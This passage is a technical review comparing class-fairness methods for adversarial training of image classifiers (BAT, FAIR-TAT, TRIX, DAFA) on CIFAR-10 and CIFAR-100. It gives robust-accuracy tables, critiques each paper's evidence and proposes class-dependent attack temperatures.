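BAT deals with the first by stopping the attack early. It runs up to 10 steps of the TRADES attack and keeps the last image that the network still classifies correctly, x_last, and the first one it misclassifies, x_first. The cross-entropy term in the loss uses x_last, and the KL term uses x_first. A cat image that the network misclassifies after two steps therefore gets a much weaker perturbation than a car image that takes eight.

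For the second observation, BAT adds

α · [ KL( U, f(x_last) ) + KL( U, f(x_first) ) ]

where U gives every class the same probability and α sets the strength. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* describes this as making the attacks spread evenly over target classes. In its algorithm, however, the term appears only in the weight update, and the attack is the ordinary one from TRADES. Minimising KL(U, f) is the same as training towards a label that gives each of ten classes 10%, including the true class. It works much like label smoothing.

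The similarity to a high attack temperature is therefore indirect. Flatter probabilities make a cross-entropy attack at T = 1 more diffuse, which can also inflate accuracy under PGD.

The evidence for the second observation is a correlation. Classes that images from other classes are often misclassified as tend to have low robust accuracy. But confusion between classes is roughly symmetric, so a class whose own images are often misclassified will usually also receive many misclassified images, whether or not the uneven errors cause its low robust accuracy.

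BAT's own results use PGD-20 and ResNet-18. The paper reports error rates, which the table shows as accuracy. For FRL, the table gives the version that did better on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 average | Worst class | CIFAR-100 average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 2 |
| TRADES | 52.6 | 26.2 | 27.1 | 3 |
| FRL | 48.7 | 23.8 | 24.6 | 3 |
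| BAT | 55.5 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 6 |

The paper's main claim is that BAT gains 5 to 10 points on the worst class. On CIFAR-10, the gain is 10.9 points over standard adversarial training, 5.9 over FRL and only 3.5 over TRADES, which BAT builds on.

The ablation suggests that the even-prediction term isn't enough by itself to improve worst-class accuracy. With early stopping, adding the term raised worst-class accuracy under PGD from 26.1% to 29.7%. When BAT used the term without early stopping, worst-class accuracy, also under PGD, was 22.3%, lower than plain TRADES.

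### FAIR-TAT: targets drawn from the network's errors

FAIR-TAT replaces the untargeted training attack with a targeted one. It scores each class by its share of all errors:

s_c = (images wrongly classified as c) / (all misclassified images)

For each training image, the method randomly draws a target class other than the true one, according to these scores. Medi and colleagues found that cat and airplane both have high scores in many robust CIFAR-10 networks, even though airplane is an easy class.

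FAIR-TAT scores individual classes rather than pairs of classes, so its targets for a given image are usually spread more evenly across classes than those of an untargeted attack. Suppose cat accounts for 20% of all errors, dog for 15% and truck for 8%. A dog picture then gets cat as its target 24% of the time (0.20 / 0.85) and truck 9% of the time. An untargeted attack would push most dog pictures towards the nearest class, very often cat.

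Medi and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks keep pushing images between similar classes and almost never towards a distinctive class, so training strengthens the distinctive class at the expense of the others. They intend to correct this by pushing some cat and dog images towards distant classes.

The next table gives their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18. Each cell shows average robust accuracy, then worst-class robust accuracy.

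| Training method | Original attack | With FAIR-TAT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.7 / 15.4 | 45.0 / 18.7 |
| The same, with CFA | 47.4 / 19.3 | 47.0 / 24.1 |
| TRADES | 49.8 / 18.7 | 48.6 / 20.8 |
| TRADES, with CFA | 50.3 / 21.3 | 49.8 / 24.0 |
| Friendly adversarial training, with CFA | 49.4 / 22.6 | 44.3 / 22.1 |

FAIR-TAT raises worst-class accuracy by 2 to 5 points in the first four rows and lowers average accuracy by up to 1.2 points. In the last row, it lowers both. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gains. For standard adversarial training, the worst-class gain is 0.1 points under PGD and 3.3 under AutoAttack, whereas masking would produce a larger gain under PGD.

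The role of the targets is less certain, because FAIR-TAT also uses CFA's perturbation sizes. Medi and colleagues write that each approach in the comparison adjusts those sizes, but they also describe the baseline as conventional adversarial training. If the baseline used 8/255 for every class, part of the gain could come from the perturbation sizes.

### TRIX: a different attack for hard and easy classes

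TRIX uses DAFA's weights to choose each class's attack. Hard classes, those with above-average weights, get the untargeted TRADES attack. For the other classes, TRIX attacks towards a wrong class chosen uniformly at random. After 70 epochs, it also uses the weights to scale the loss and the perturbation size, as DAFA does.

Medi and colleagues first tried random targets for every class. This is the closest experiment to a training attack that favours no wrong class. Compared with ordinary TRADES, it lowered accuracy on hard classes such as cat and dog, both on clean images and under PGD, and slightly raised accuracy on some easy classes. They tested with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

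Random targets and a high temperature both put less pressure on the boundary between cats and dogs, but in different ways. A random target pushes one cat picture firmly towards truck and the next towards frog, whereas a high temperature pushes each picture away from cat with little preference among the wrong classes.

Another experiment compares TRIX's mixed attack with the ordinary TRADES attack at three levels of class weighting. Each cell gives average and worst-class robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

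| Class weighting | TRADES attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.46 / 26.80 | 53.86 / 28.23 |
| Perturbation size only | 54.56 / 31.20 | 53.45 / 30.70 |
| Perturbation size and loss weight | 54.16 / 36.50 | 53.21 / 38.90 |

The mixed attack changes the worst class by +1.4, −0.5 and +2.4 points, and lowers the average by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Loss weighting again has a larger effect, adding 5.3 points with the TRADES attack and 8.2 with the mixed attack.

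Medi and colleagues also offer a theorem to justify the mixture, but its argument fails, so the evidence for TRIX is experimental. They place K classes at equal intervals on a line and claim that separating one class from all the others needs much larger weights than separating it from one. But a single linear boundary can't separate a middle class from neighbours on both sides. For a class at the end, a boundary that separates it from its nearest neighbour by the required margin also separates it from the rest, with no larger weights.

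### The same methods under stronger attacks

Three papers compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10. All the methods build on TRADES. The first two columns are for ResNet-18 under adaptive AutoAttack, and the last is for PreActResNet-18 under AutoAttack. Each cell gives average and worst-class robust accuracy.

| Method | Tests in *DAFA* | Tests in the TRIX paper | Tests in the FAIR-TAT paper |
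|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.80 / 21.31 | 49.74 / 23.11 | 49.8 / 18.7 |
| CFA | 50.78 / 27.62 | 50.81 / 26.89 | 50.3 / 21.3 |
| BAT | 45.89 / 17.82 | 46.01 / 18.50 | 44.1 / 18.7 |
| FAIR-TAT | – | 50.32 / 28.13 | 48.6 / 20.8 |
| DAFA | 49.05 / 30.53 | 49.45 / 30.20 | – |
| TRIX | – | 49.09 / 32.65 | – |

BAT's advantage over TRADES disappears. Its average accuracy is about 4 to 6 points lower than that of TRADES in all three tests. Its worst-class accuracy matches that of TRADES in one test and is 3.5 to 4.6 points lower in the other two. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison with ABSLD, BAT also had lower worst-class accuracy than TRADES under AutoAttack.

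Gradient masking explains only part of this. In the FAIR-TAT paper's tests, BAT's average fell by 5.7 points from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 3.3 for TRADES. But BAT already had a lower worst-class result than TRADES under PGD, at 22.1% against 24.3%, so its original advantage didn't reappear even under a similar attack. Those tests used the last checkpoint of each run, which may have hurt some methods more than others.

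BAT keeps its advantage on clean images. In *DAFA*'s tests, it correctly classified 74.0% of clean images in its worst class, compared with 65.7% for TRADES. Training on images that only just cross the decision boundary probably explains this, since friendly adversarial training uses similar images and also has high clean accuracy.

TRIX leads DAFA on the worst class by 2.5 points in the table, but by only 0.7 on a PreActResNet-18 and 1.4 on a WideResNet-28-10. TRIX is ahead in all three comparisons, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the standard deviations are mostly around one point. Most of TRIX's advantage over TRADES comes from the weighting it shares with DAFA.

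### Even targets or likely ones

The argument for even targets is that they reduce competition between the cat and dog classes and put some of the pressure on easy classes. The argument for likely targets is that real attackers aim for the nearest boundary, which for most cat pictures is with another animal, so training against attacks that push cats towards trucks helps little.

BAT's results don't show which of these arguments is right, because its even-prediction term isn't part of the attack and its gain over TRADES disappears under stronger tests. FAIR-TAT's worst-class gains give some support to spreading targets across classes. But its targets still favour classes that examples are often misclassified as, and perturbation size is hard to rule out as a cause of the gains. Its main tables compare the method with untargeted attacks, not with targets spread evenly across classes.

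TRIX gives the most direct evidence on how to choose the attack's target class. Using random targets for all classes hurt the hard ones. Using them only for easy classes did no clear harm to the worst class and may have helped it slightly. These results favour likely targets for hard classes but don't settle the choice for easy ones.

A single high temperature in the training attack would resemble the version of TRIX's experiment that hurt the cat and dog classes. It would be more promising to use a low temperature for hard classes and a higher one for easy classes, perhaps 0.5 for cats and 5 for cars. This would imitate TRIX's mixed attack without choosing explicit targets. The attack would have to use cross-entropy, because the TRADES attack follows changes in probability and responds to temperature differently.

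The gain in worst-class accuracy would probably be small. Mixing attacks without class weighting raised TRIX's worst-class accuracy by 1.4 points, and DAFA's perturbation sizes added 2.3 points. If worst-class accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, detecting a gain of 1.4 points with 80% probability would take about ten runs of each version.
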